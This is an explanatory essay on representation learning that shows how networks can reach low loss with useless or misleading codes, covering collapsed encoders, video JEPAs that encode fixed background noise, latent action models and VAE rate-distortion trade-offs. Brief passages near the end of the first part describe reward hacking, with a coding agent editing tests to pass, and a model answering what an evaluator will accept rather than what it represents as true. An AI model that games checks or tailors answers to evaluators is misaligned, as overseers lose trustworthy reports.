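# Low training loss without the intended representation

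## What a loss value measures and what it leaves open

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to make another number, the loss, as small as possible. The loss measures how badly the network did at a task. For example, it might measure how far the network's predicted house prices were from the real ones, or how little probability the network gave to the word that came next in a text. The network's designer chooses the formula for the loss, which is called the training objective.

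Designers often want something that the loss formula does not include. As a network turns an input into an output, it computes a representation, a list of internal numbers that stands for the input. The representation is also called the input's code, and the part of the network that computes it is the encoder. Single components or directions of the list are features. A designer may hope that the features will track the objects in a video, or separate true sentences from false ones. The intended property is the one the designer hopes for. The loss does not measure it directly, so the designer picks an objective that looks hard to satisfy without it and trusts that a network with a low loss will have it. This often works, but in a good number of cases the loss went low and the property was missing, and in some of them the features were pure noise.

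### The constant encoder

The gap is easiest to see in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabelled data. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) describes the general method, which is to train a network on a task whose answers come from the raw data, such as guessing a hidden word, and hope that it learns features useful for other tasks. A common version for images trains an encoder to give similar codes to two crops of the same photo. Two crops of a dog photo share little except the dog, so an encoder that matches them ought to represent the dog.

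Suppose the code has two numbers and the loss is the squared distance between the codes of two crops, averaged over photos. One encoder gives the crops of a dog photo the codes (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), and the crops of a truck photo (0.1, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.7). The squared distances are 0.02 and 0.05, so the loss is 0.035. This encoder is useful because the first number alone distinguishes the dog from the truck. A second encoder gives every crop of every photo the code (1, 0). Its loss is zero, the lowest possible value, so it does better than the first encoder on the only measure that training uses, even though its codes contain no information about the photos.

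An encoder like this is an unintended solution, a setting of the weights that reaches a low loss without the intended property. This particular kind is complete collapse: every input gets the same code. (There is also a partial kind, in which the codes vary but use only a few of their dimensions.)

Chen and He (2020) observed collapse in real networks in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*. They trained an image encoder on pairs of crops, with a loss that depends on the angle between the two codes. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the codes point the same way. They compared two training runs that differed only in whether they used stop-gradient, an operation that treats one of the two codes as a fixed target while the weights update. Without stop-gradient, the loss dropped to −1 almost immediately and the outputs became constant. Chen and He then froze each encoder and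 trained a simple classifier on its codes to identify the object in a photo from 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 0.1% with the collapsed encoder, the same as guessing, and 67.7% with the encoder trained using stop-gradient.

The classifier in that test is a probe, a small model trained on a frozen representation to find out whether a given quantity can be read from it. Chen and He point out that a chance-level score does not by itself prove collapse, because a run whose loss diverged would score the same. Their evidence for collapse was a minimal loss together with constant outputs.

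Stop-gradient changes the path that training takes, and so where it ends up, but not the value of the loss. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (Hong, 2026) proves for a closely related objective that a constant encoder attains −1, the best possible score, with or without stop-gradient. Stop-gradient's effect is an example of inductive bias, meaning whatever in the architecture, the data, the initial weights or the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) determines which of several low-loss solutions training finds. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates inductive bias with polynomials. If the data lie on a straight line, a polynomial with many terms can fit them perfectly in many ways, most of which vary wildly between the points. With an added penalty that grows with the power of each term, the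 fit is the straight line.

### Three ways to come apart

A model can reach a low loss without having the intended property. Many solutions may have the same loss, an unwanted solution may have a lower loss or be easier to reach, or part of the drop in loss may come from a source the designer did not account for.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained two language models that reached nearly the same loss but differed in how well a probe could recover a hidden grammatical symbol. The models learned to fill in missing words in artificial text from a grammar the researchers had written, so the lowest possible loss could be calculated as 3.196. A model trained in the normal way reached 3.204, and a second model of the same size, trained with an extra objective meant to spoil its features, reached 3.206. The probe scored 49.2% on the normal model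 and 42.3% on the spoiled one. It scored only 39.7% on a lookup table that has the lowest possible loss but represents a sentence as just the list of correct probabilities for the missing word.

The same work describes a case where noise in training favours the features that transfer. The task is to fill in one hidden bracket in a string with equal numbers of left and right brackets. A network can do this with two neurons that count which kind is missing, or with many neurons that have random weights and a final layer fitted on top. Both networks reach a loss of zero, but only the counting features transfer to a new task, measuring how unbalanced an arbitrary string is. Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solution, the one whose loss is least sensitive to small changes in the weights, transfers in this way. They also prove, under assumptions about how the best solutions connect to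 each other, that ordinary training drifts towards flatter solutions. This is encouraging, but the benefit comes from the inductive bias of training rather than from the loss.

An encoder that has lost the intended content can have exactly the same loss as one that has kept it. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026) and *UWM-JEPA* (2026) both study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the code of one part of the data from the code of another. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* proves that, in its setting, the loss is identical whether the encoder keeps all of the recoverable content or none of it, so no check based on the loss could catch the failure. *UWM-JEPA* describes a more common problem. Many designs add terms to the objective to discourage collapse, and these terms hold the total near a fixed value above zero, so healthy and collapsed encoders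 can produce almost the same training curve. Its remedy is to fit a probe on a small labelled set and score it on held-out data.

The constant encoder is a worse problem than a tie, because it gets a lower loss than the good solution. Hong trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to predict the code of the next patch of an image from the patches before it, again with −1 as the perfect loss. The standard version finished at −0.926, and a probe on its best layer classified the digit correctly 87.3% of the time. Without stop-gradient, the loss was a perfect −1.000, but the best probe score was 60.0%. Another variant used the current patch as the target, so the network could solve the task by copying. It also reached −1.000, with a best probe score of 50.1%. Choosing the model with the lowest loss would therefore have meant choosing a bad one. These were short runs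 with a single random seed, and a classifier on the raw pixels beat them all at 91.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos, the probe scores did not separate the versions.

The same reversal can happen within one training run. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) trained networks to match the codes of images to the codes of their class labels, allowing both sets of codes to change. Accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then fell, while the loss kept decreasing. They attribute this to a few images that the network cannot classify consistently, which slowly pull the label codes together long after the useful learning is over. When they added stop-gradient, accuracy stayed high and the loss levelled off at a higher value.

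Whether training reaches the bad solution depends on more than the loss formula. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) analyses JEPA training in terms of two forces, one that builds up each component of the code and one that shrinks it. In its simplified linear model, a component survives if the ratio of the first to the second is above 1 and collapses if it is below 1. The predictor's capacity and the way the designer masks the data also affect the outcome.

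A different objective can rule out the constant encoder. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) trains the network to pick out the true next state from a batch of candidates. If all codes are the same, the network cannot tell the candidates apart, and the loss equals that of a uniform guess, which is the natural logarithm of the number of candidates (about 5.5 for a batch of 256). If some encoder places the true state closer than the average candidate, some small step away from the constant encoder always lowers the loss. No run in the paper's experiments collapsed. However, the objective rules out only the constant encoder and does not determine which differences between candidates the codes capture.

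Uncounted sources are harder to spot, because the loss really does improve and the designer credits the wrong cause. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a network that diagnosed skin lesions by relying heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. If 50 of 100 photos show cancers, and ink appears on 40 of those and on nothing else, a rule that looks only for ink gets 90 right. A network that gets 92 right may therefore have learned almost nothing about skin. The ink rule is a baseline, a simple or deliberately limited model whose score shows how well a model can do without the intended property. The example also shows that the three ways overlap. As D'Amour and colleagues note, the doctor may have known things that the photo does not show, so the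 best-scoring predictor has to use the ink.

The loss can still be a useful guide. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, agree that the losses of recent JEPAs track usefulness poorly, and they offer a better objective whose added term pushes the codes to spread out evenly in all directions. Across many runs, the ranking by training loss had a correlation of about 85% with the ranking by probe accuracy, and nearly 99% once they rescaled the loss. However, codes can satisfy the added term without spreading out in all directions. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, constructed batches of codes that used only 32 of 64 dimensions and tuned them to pass, and 90% of the batches passed. The two results are compatible, because a loss can rank ordinary runs well without guaranteeing anything about a particular run.

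### Ties that do no harm

Some ties in loss do not matter because the tied codes contain the same information. For example, replacing the two numbers in the earlier dog code (0.9, 0.1) with their sum and difference gives (1.0, 0.8). The original numbers can be recovered, since half the sum of the new numbers is 0.9 and half their difference is 0.1. In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) state the general version for an encoder *f*, a predictor *p* and any invertible matrix *A*, meaning any linear re-mixing that can be undone. The encoder output *f*(*x*) becomes *A f*(*x*), and the predictor output *p*(*z*) becomes *A p*(*A*⁻¹*z*). The new predictor undoes the mixing, predicts as before and mixes the result again, so a loss of zero stays zero. A linear probe's weights can also be adjusted to compensate for the mixing. Zhang and colleagues found that encoders trained separately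 on different views of the same scenes produced codes related by approximately such a map.

Re-mixing is harmless if the designer only wants the information to be there, but not if the designer wants the first number to mean "dog", because re-mixing destroys that meaning.

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) established that, for a broad class of models that includes many classifiers and language models, the representation is fixed up to a linear map. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) explain that this requires two models to give exactly the same output probabilities and to have representations that span the whole space. They show that nearly equal probabilities are not enough by constructing pairs of models whose outputs become arbitrarily close while their representations stay fixed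 and are not linearly related. Two classifiers can both get arbitrarily close to a perfect loss in this way, and Nielsen and colleagues found a similar mismatch between real networks trained on CIFAR-10. Since real training ends near the optimum and hardly ever at it, the theorem gives less assurance than it seems to that models with the same loss differ only in harmless ways.

### Overfitting and reward hacking

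Loss can also be low on new data without the intended representation, so overfitting does not explain all these cases. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes overfitting as doing well on training data and poorly on test data. The standard check is to compute the loss on data the network has never seen. The constant encoder sends new photos to (1, 0) too, so its loss on them is also zero. Liu and colleagues could generate as much new text as they liked, so their models did not have to rely on memorising a limited sample, yet the differences between features remained. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. They found that such models, some differing only in the random seed, behaved quite differently on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses.

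Reward hacking is a more closely related problem. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score through behaviour that its designer did not want, as when a coding agent told to make the tests pass edits the tests. The fault is in the behaviour that earned the score, and a person can see it by reading the log. A model with a bad representation, however, may produce scored outputs that are just what the designer asked for.

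Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, care about this because some of the properties they want, such as honesty, are internal. One model might answer a question by reporting what it represents as true, and another by predicting which answer the evaluator will accept. As long as the evaluator can check the answers, the two models may agree on every question, and any loss computed from those answers is then the same for both. Their answers differ on questions that nobody can check, where honesty matters most. Researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge try to read out what a model represents as true regardless of what it answers, but the probes they use are also trained, with losses of their own.

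## Video models that encode background noise

A designer can easily rule out the constant encoder by adding a loss term that rises when every input gets the same code. Models that learn from video can still fail in a less obvious way, by producing codes that vary as much as the added term requires and are easy to predict from one frame to the next, but contain only the noise in the background.

### Predicting codes instead of pixels

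A world model is a network that learns how a scene changes. A robot, for example, can use one to plan. The most common way to train a world model is to have it predict the next frame of a video pixel by pixel. Sobal and colleagues (2022) note in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* that a pixel loss makes no distinction between important and unimportant objects, so a small object that matters can vanish from the model. A JEPA for video predicts the code of the next frame instead of its pixels. The code doesn't have to describe every leaf on a tree, so the hope is that the encoder will drop whatever is unpredictable and keep the objects.

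In Sobal and colleagues' version, an encoder *g* turns each frame *o*ₜ into a code *s*ₜ = *g*(*o*ₜ) of 512 numbers. A predictor *f* takes a code and an action (here, how far an object moves in that step) and predicts the next code. It receives the encoder's code for the first frame only, and after that it uses its own previous prediction, so *ŝ*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*ŝ*ₜ, *a*ₜ). The loss compares each prediction *ŝ*ₜ with the encoder's code *s*ₜ.

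Here too, a constant encoder would make the prediction perfect. Sobal and colleagues tried two ways of preventing this, both borrowed from training on images. One is VICReg, whose loss is a weighted sum of three terms, computed over a batch of clips:

- The prediction term is the squared distance ‖*ŝ*ₜ − *s*ₜ‖², averaged over clips and time steps.
- The variance term is max(0, *γ* − √(Var(*s*ⱼ) + *ε*)), averaged over the components *j* of the code. Var(*s*ⱼ) is how much component *j* varies between clips at the same time step, *γ* is the spread the designer requires, and *ε* is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. The term falls to zero once the component's standard deviation reaches *γ*.
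- The covariance term adds up the covariances (usually squared) between different components. It is zero when no two components rise and fall together.

The variance term rules out the constant encoder. The covariance term rules out a code whose components all repeat the same information.

The other method is a contrastive loss called InfoNCE, which the image-training method SimCLR uses. For clip *i* at a given time step, the loss is

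−log [ exp(sim(*s*ᵢ, *ŝ*ᵢ)/*τ*) / ( exp(sim(*s*ᵢ, *ŝ*ᵢ)/*τ*) + Σₖ exp(sim(*s*ᵢ, *s*ₖ)/*τ*) ) ]

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two codes, *τ* is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in angle, and *k* runs over the other clips in the batch. The codes of the other clips are called negatives. The loss is low when the predicted code points the same way as the real one and the negatives point elsewhere. Like the earlier objective of picking the true next state from a batch, this rules out the constant encoder.

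### A perfect loss from pure noise

Sobal and colleagues consider videos with a background of random speckle that differs between clips but stays the same throughout each one. They work out what happens to each VICReg term when an encoder copies some of the background pixels into its code and ignores the rest of the frame.

The background is constant within a clip, so the code is too, and *s*ₜ₊₁ = *s*ₜ. A predictor that ignores the action and returns its input, *f*(*s*, *a*) = *s*, therefore makes the prediction term zero. Across clips, each component of the code varies randomly with standard deviation *σ*. The variance term is also zero if *σ* is large enough compared with *γ*, and the encoder can ensure this by multiplying even faint noise by a constant. Different components copy different pixels, whose noise is independent, so the covariance term is zero apart from chance correlations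 in a finite batch. Apart from those correlations, the total loss is zero even though the code contains only noise.

In a small example without chance correlations, the code copies two pixels, *γ* is 1, and the batch has four clips with the codes (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each code stays the same throughout its clip, so the prediction error is zero. Each component has a standard deviation of about 1.15, which is above *γ*. The products of the two components are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which add up to zero, so the covariance is zero. These codes satisfy every term in the loss, but they can't be used to locate anything in the video.

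InfoNCE has the same problem. Sobal and colleagues rely on Wang and Isola's theorem that, with unlimited negatives, the loss is at its minimum if each prediction points in exactly the same direction as its target and the codes spread evenly over all directions. The copied noise meets the first condition because it never changes within a clip, and the second because vectors of independent Gaussian noise point in every direction equally often. For example, if the code has 512 components, *τ* is 0.1 and the batch has 256 clips, the loss of the noise code is about 0.013, compared with 5.5 for a random guess, because random directions in 512 dimensions are almost at right angles to each other.

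Encoding noise lowers the InfoNCE loss even more than encoding an object's position. If two clips in a batch show the object in the same place, encoding position gives them similar representations, which raises the loss. Encoding speckle avoids this because the speckle differs between the clips.

### The moving dot

The derivation shows that a noise code has a perfect loss, but not that training would produce one. To test whether it would, Sobal and colleagues made videos of a blurred dot moving around a unit square, in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each video had 17 frames, and the action at each step was the dot's displacement. They overlaid the frames with random pixels or photos from CIFAR-10. In some videos the noise stayed the same throughout, and in others it changed with every frame.

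Sobal and colleagues trained the models on one million clips and then froze them. They trained a linear probe on 300,000 clips to read the dot's position from the predicted codes at all 17 time steps, and measured its error on another 10,000. A supervised baseline, the same network trained directly on the true positions, shows how low the error can go. A second baseline, which always guesses the centre of the square, gives the error with no information about the dot's position.

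Every method located the dot well without noise, and nearly as well when the noise changed every frame. Both JEPAs failed when the noise was fixed, whether the background was random pixels or photos. A model that had the same encoder and predictor but reconstructed pixels did well in all settings up to a noise level of 1.5, where the brightest noise pixel is 1.5 times as bright as the dot. Bad tuning probably doesn't explain the JEPAs' failure, since Sobal and colleagues tried 100 random configurations for each type and level of noise.

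The JEPAs coped with changing noise, as the designers of JEPAs had hoped. They did so with the settings tuned on clean videos, whereas pixel reconstruction did much worse until Sobal and colleagues retuned it. The encoder probably drops changing noise because it is impossible to predict, and keeps fixed noise because it is trivial to predict.

A failed probe shows that the position is missing, but not what the code contains instead. A second experiment, without noise, comes closer to showing this. It uses three dots in separate colour channels: one moves according to the known actions, one stays still, and one moves according to actions the model isn't given. A good code would encode the positions of the first two. The table gives the error in reading each dot's position, in units of the square's side length.

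| Method | Dot moved by known actions | Stationary dot | Dot moved by unknown actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the centre | 0.304 | 0.289 | 0.304 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.265 | 0.278 |
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.066 | 0.273 |
| JEPA with InfoNCE | 0.193 | 0.025 | 0.193 |
| Pixel reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.182 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.272 | 0.298 |
| Supervised | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.180 |

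Both JEPAs kept the stationary dot and mostly lost the others. Training with VICReg made the controlled dot harder to decode than it was from the code of a network with random weights. Inverse dynamics, which trains the encoder by predicting the action from two consecutive codes, keeps the controlled dot but loses the stationary one, which no action moves.

Sobal and colleagues used toy videos and tested only two ways of preventing collapse. In 2022, they were only guessing that a JEPA trained on dash-cam footage might learn the patterns of the clouds instead of the behaviour of other drivers.

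### Drawing the negatives from the same clip

The failure also occurs with real video and a different model. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, reproduced it on the moving dot and then on video of a real pendulum. For the pendulum they used DySIB, a model also trained with InfoNCE, which compresses two frames at a time and predicts the code of the next two. They again added either changing or fixed noise.

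A DySIB code can have as few as two numbers, so it can be plotted. Without added noise, the codes formed a ring, and position on the ring matched the pendulum's angle. The ring survived changing noise, but with fixed noise it broke up into clusters that belonged to particular clips. The plot is more direct evidence than a failed probe because it shows what the codes were organised around. Adding more clips did not help, and neither did using longer ones, because a longer clip just keeps the same noise pattern predictable for longer.

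Gulati and Nemenman also tested noise that lasts for a while and then fades. Each pixel's noise is a mixture of its previous value and a new random draw, with a persistence *r* between 0 and 1. The noise is new in every frame at *r* = 0 and fixed at *r* = 1. For values in between, it lasts roughly −1/ln *r* frames, or about 9.5 frames at *r* = 0.9. On the dot videos, the standard model's error rose steadily as the noise lasted longer, until it was close to the error expected from guessing.

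To fix this, Gulati and Nemenman kept the InfoNCE formula but changed the negatives, which are normally frames from other clips at the same time step. They used the other frames of the same clip instead, so the predicted code for frame 8 must match frame 8 better than it matches frames 1 to 7 and 9 to 17. All 17 frames have the same speckle, so the model can't use it to tell them apart, but it can use the position of the dot. With this change, the error under fixed noise stayed close to the supervised baseline for both the dot and the pendulum, and the ring reappeared.

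Standard InfoNCE training raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the predicted code and the real one, given the time step. When the negatives come from the same clip, the bound is on the mutual information given the clip. Knowing the clip already determines anything that stays constant within it, so encoding those constant features does not raise the bound.

The repair has several limits:

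- The error still peaks when the noise lasts about as long as the clip. Such noise changes enough to tell frames apart and slowly enough to be predictable. Longer clips shrank the peak but never removed it.
- Each clip has to cover a good part of what the system can do. A clip in which the dot hardly moves gives the encoder little to learn from.
- If a clip of a swinging pendulum covers more than one period, it contains frames in which the pendulum is in exactly the same state, and the loss pushes their codes apart.
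- Gulati and Nemenman tested only contrastive losses. VICReg has no negatives to replace.

The repair also discards anything useful that stays constant within a clip, like the stationary dot in the earlier experiment or the layout of a room. Whether a fixed background is noise or information depends on what the designer wants the code for, so it can't be determined from the video alone.

### Whether the noise code has an advantage

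More than one code can reach zero loss. In the moving-dot videos, the dot's next position follows exactly from its current position and the action, so a predictor could also reach zero loss with a code that tracks the dot. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the derivation by Sobal and colleagues, which shows that a useless encoder can reach zero loss but not whether the objective favours it over a useful one. They also point out that the derivation covers only Gaussian noise and assumes a predictor that copies its input. They prove two stronger results.

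Some anti-collapse terms depend only on the overall distribution of the codes, pooled over clips and time steps. They include VICReg's variance and covariance terms and LeJEPA's SIGReg. Such terms can't rule out an encoder that encodes only the background if the background is constant within each clip, varies continuously between clips, and can be read from a single frame. The encoder can convert the background into a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, then convert that number into codes with whatever distribution the term requires. This satisfies the term exactly, and a predictor that copies its input has zero prediction loss. Because this works for any required distribution, a term has to compare codes at different times to exclude this solution.

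The other result is a lower bound on the prediction loss. Even with full knowledge of the current scene and the action, some of the next code may still be uncertain, for instance because a robot's gripper slips or a person walks past. Zhang, Terver and colleagues prove that the prediction loss is always at least as large as this leftover variance, which is zero for a code that contains only the background and positive for a code that includes anything partly random. So the background code is always among the best solutions. It beats every code that includes some real unpredictability, and ties only with codes whose next value follows completely from the current code and the action. The theorem doesn't determine which of the tied codes training finds; that depends on the inductive bias of training.

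On real video, the models encoded the background. Zhang, Terver and colleagues trained on DROID, a collection of robot recordings in which the scene, lighting and objects change from one episode to the next. They scored plans by how closely the arm's path followed an expert's, where 100% is the expert's path and 0% is an arm that doesn't move. They trained fifteen models with SIGReg at five strengths, and in all fifteen, the predictor's output barely depended on the actions. At the highest strength, the score peaked at about 8% and then fell to −81% as training went on, and only about 1% of the variation in the code was within clips. With an added inverse-dynamics loss, the score was 31% and the share of variation within clips was 12%. In another set of runs, the models with SIGReg but no inverse-dynamics loss used many dimensions of their codes and still planned only about as well as a motionless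 arm, so a check for collapsed dimensions would not have detected the problem.

The inverse-dynamics loss works because it compares codes across time. If the code is constant within a clip, two consecutive codes contain no information about the action between them beyond what the background reveals. If the background does not predict the actions and they have a variance of 1, the model can do no better than guess the average action, which gives a loss of at least 1. With a weight of 50, this adds at least 50 to the total loss. However, this method needs recorded actions, which most video doesn't have. Zhang, Terver and colleagues tried rewarding codes for changing over time instead. This stopped the predictor from ignoring the actions, but planning in these runs was never clearly better than leaving the arm motionless.

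Their analysis also explains why the problem is easy to miss in a simulator. If every clip has the same background, an encoder that reads only the background gives every clip the same code, which SIGReg prevents. Their simulated environments had a fixed camera and background, so they didn't need inverse dynamics. Designers normally want varied scenes in their data, but the variety in real scenes made it possible for an encoder to satisfy SIGReg by reading only the background.

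The same tendency can also be useful. H-JEPA stacks several JEPAs, each predicting further ahead than the one below. On a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the higher levels lost the fast leg movements and kept the robot's position, which is what matters for planning a route. The success rate was 73% with three levels and 18% with one.

### Which features a JEPA keeps

*Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) argues that the usual summary, that JEPAs prefer slow features, is too simple because it is based on each feature in isolation. For example, if a traffic light changes at random, its next colour is unpredictable, which counts against encoding the light. But its current colour helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will move, so if the code includes the cyclist, leaving out the light makes the prediction worse.

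They prove that, out of all the sets of features that fit the code's capacity, an ideally trained encoder keeps the one whose present values give the most information about its own future values. This is the set *S* that maximises the mutual information *I*(*Y*ₜ(*S*); *Y*ₜ₊₁(*S*)), where *Y*ₜ(*S*) is the values of those features at time *t*. Fixed noise does very well by this measure because its present determines its future completely. Noise that changes every frame gives no information about its own future or anything else's, so keeping it adds nothing to the measure.

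To test the idea, Levy and colleagues made a sequence of collages, each with two images and a coloured light. At each step, a new image replaced one of the two. With probability *q*, the light's colour determined which one was replaced, and otherwise the choice was random. Each of the light's two colours was always equally likely to come next. The code had only three dimensions, so it could not hold everything. As *q* increased, a probe could read the light's colour from the code more accurately, although the colour never became easier to predict. If slowness or predictability alone determined what the encoder kept, it would have dropped the light at every value of *q*.

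In another experiment, the collage had two independent pairs of images, A/B and C/D. Within each pair, one image sometimes moved to the other's place in the next frame. When Levy and colleagues made C more likely to reappear as D, the code represented C and D better and A and B worse, even though nothing about A and B had changed. So whether a model represents an object can depend on what else is in the video.

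Levy and colleagues suggest that giving the predictor the agent's actions should favour the things the agent affects, but this may not be enough. In the moving-dot experiment, the predictor received the actions and the JEPAs still failed to encode the dot. The fixed noise was perfectly predictable, so knowing the actions could at best make the dot equally predictable. The theory also covers only ideally trained encoders, and the experiments used tiny codes and artificial sequences. The experiments confirm the direction of the effects, but not how large they would be in a big model trained on real video.

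### Latent action models

Latent action models have nearly the opposite problem. They can end up encoding a moving background instead of the action, though a still background does no harm. These models are meant to extract something like action labels from ordinary video, which is plentiful, whereas recordings of robots with their actions are expensive. An inverse model takes two consecutive frames and produces a short code *z*. A forward model takes the earlier frame and *z* and reconstructs the later frame, with the squared error of the reconstruction as the loss. Because *z* is too small to hold a whole frame, the designer hopes that it will hold only what changed, and that what changed is the action.

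Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed a linear version. The later frame is *o*′ = *o* + *q* + *ε*, where *q* is the change the action causes and *ε* is every other change. The inverse model is *z* = *Co* + *Do*′ and the forward model is *ô*′ = *Ao* + *Bz*, with *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* as the matrices to learn. If neither kind of change is correlated with the current frame, the loss reduces to

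E‖(*BD* − *I*)(*q* + *ε*)‖²

where E is the average over the data and *I* is the identity matrix. This is the loss of principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Only the sum *q* + *ε* appears in it, so the loss makes no difference between a change that the agent caused and one that it didn't. The code simply takes the largest changes first.

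Suppose the action moves an arm and produces changes with a variance of 1, while a passer-by produces changes with a variance of 4 in a different direction, and *z* is a single number. The loss is 4 if *z* encodes the arm, because the passer-by's changes are left unexplained, but only 1 if *z* encodes the passer-by, even though *z* then contains no information about the action.

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues found this in simulations with eight-dimensional actions. The code captured the action first when the changes caused by other agents had half the standard deviation of those caused by the action. When the other agents' changes had twice the standard deviation, the code captured them first, and no code size excluded them. Sensor noise that was equally strong in all directions did almost no harm, because it doesn't alter which directions vary most. Expert demonstrations caused a different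 problem. If an expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the forward model can infer the action's effect from the current frame, so *z* doesn't need to encode it.

In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) extend the linear analysis. The forward model has to reconstruct the new background, and only *z* gives it information about that background. They prove that if the background noise varies in every direction, *z* depends on the next frame's background in every solution with the lowest possible loss.

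They also tested an existing nonlinear model, LAPA, on robot videos, pairing each video with a copy in which a different robot made the same movement. They gave the inverse model the current frame from the original and the next frame from the copy, then gave the forward model the resulting *z* and the original frame. If *z* held only the movement, the output would show the original robot. Instead, it looked like the other robot, because *z* had also encoded the appearance of the next frame and the forward model reproduced it.

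In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) measured how much distractors harm latent action learning by adding moving background videos, camera shake and colour changes to videos of four simulated bodies that run, hop or walk. They used LAPO, the model that many later ones build on, to infer latent actions from unlabelled video, and trained a policy to imitate those actions. They then used a small number of labelled recordings to translate the latent actions into real ones. With the distractors, this worked less well than ignoring the unlabelled video and imitating the labelled recordings directly.

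Several changes to the model, including a much larger code and no pixel reconstruction, made a linear probe for the true actions eight times as accurate but at most doubled performance. The probe measured whether the actions could be recovered from the code, not how much background the code also contained, and the policy had to imitate that background too. The benefit of a larger code fits the linear analysis, because if background fills the first dimensions, the code needs more dimensions to include the action.

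Using the labels earlier helped most. Nikulin and colleagues took the same few labelled recordings, at most 2.5% of the data, and trained the model to predict their actions from *z* while it was still learning. Performance rose about fourfold, to 44% of what a policy achieves with labels for the entire dataset. In the linear simulation by Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, labels for 1% of the data were enough to make the code capture the action despite strong distractions. A few labels help this much because they distinguish *q* from *ε*, which the reconstruction loss treats alike. They don't remove all of the background, since Nikulin and colleagues could still reconstruct the distracting videos from the internal representations of the model trained with labels. When they trained on three of the bodies and transferred to the fourth, the model with labels did no better than plain imitation of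 the labelled recordings.

Besides labels, segmentation masks can show a model which changes matter. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) used an off-the-shelf segmentation model to find the agent's pixels and computed the reconstruction loss only on those. On the same four bodies with distractions, this cut the probe's error from 0.51 to 0.23, close to the 0.22 of a model trained with action labels. The policy's return, as a share of the expert's, rose from 8% to 36%, while the model with labels reached 57%. Some of this gain is unrelated to distractions, since the mask also raised the return on clean video from 24% to 49%. The method also needs someone to draw a box around the agent in the first frame, which supplies information that the reconstruction loss could not.

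## Encoders that meet an information objective with poor codes

The video models kept the wrong part of the input, but an objective that rewards information about the whole input can also reach its best value with a poor code. Some of these objectives train a second network to rebuild the input from its code, and others maximise a measure of how much information the code carries. Some of the poor codes are empty, and others contain everything about the input in a form that a simple probe cannot use.

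### The two parts of a variational autoencoder's loss

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an input into a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from the code. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder gives each input *x* a probability distribution over codes, *e*(*z*|*x*), instead of a single code. This distribution is usually a Gaussian with its own centre and width. The decoder takes a code *z* drawn from it and assigns a probability *d*(*x*|*z*) to every possible input. The model also has a prior *m*(*z*), a distribution over codes that doesn't depend on the input. After training, a user can draw a code from the prior and decode it to get a new image.

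Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, write the loss as *D* + *R*, where

*D* = E[−log *d*(*x*|*z*)]

*R* = E[log (*e*(*z*|*x*) / *m*(*z*))]

and E is the average over inputs and their codes. The distortion *D* is the reconstruction error, which is low when the decoder gives the true input a high probability. The rate *R* measures how far the cloud for a particular input is from the prior, and it is an upper limit on how much information the code carries about the input. Both are in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. (The ELBO of the title is the negative of this loss.)

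Suppose one VAE has a distortion of 80 and a rate of 0, and another has a distortion of 60 and a rate of 20. The loss is the sum of distortion and rate, so it is 80 for both and doesn't distinguish them. The first model's code carries no information about the input, because the encoder gives every input the same distribution over codes. The second model's code carries up to 20 nats, far more than the 2.3 nats needed to identify one of ten equally common digits.

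Alemi and colleagues show that the sum of rate and distortion can't fall below the entropy of the data, a fixed measure of how varied the data are. A flexible enough model can reach this minimum at any rate from zero to the entropy. The best solutions therefore range from an empty code to a perfect copy of the input.

The experiments covered 209 training runs on MNIST, using 12 architectures and different weights on the rate. The table shows four runs of one architecture with a strong decoder.

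| Weight on the rate | Rate | Distortion | Sum | Reconstructed digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Unrelated to the input |
| 1.00 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Same digit and stroke width, different details |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | Same digit in the same style |
| 0.10 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Nearly exact copies |

The sums for the first two runs differ by only 0.3, but the first model turned an 8 into a 3, while the second kept the digit. New images sampled from the first model still looked good. The lowest sum among all 209 runs, 80.2, came from a model with a rate of zero.

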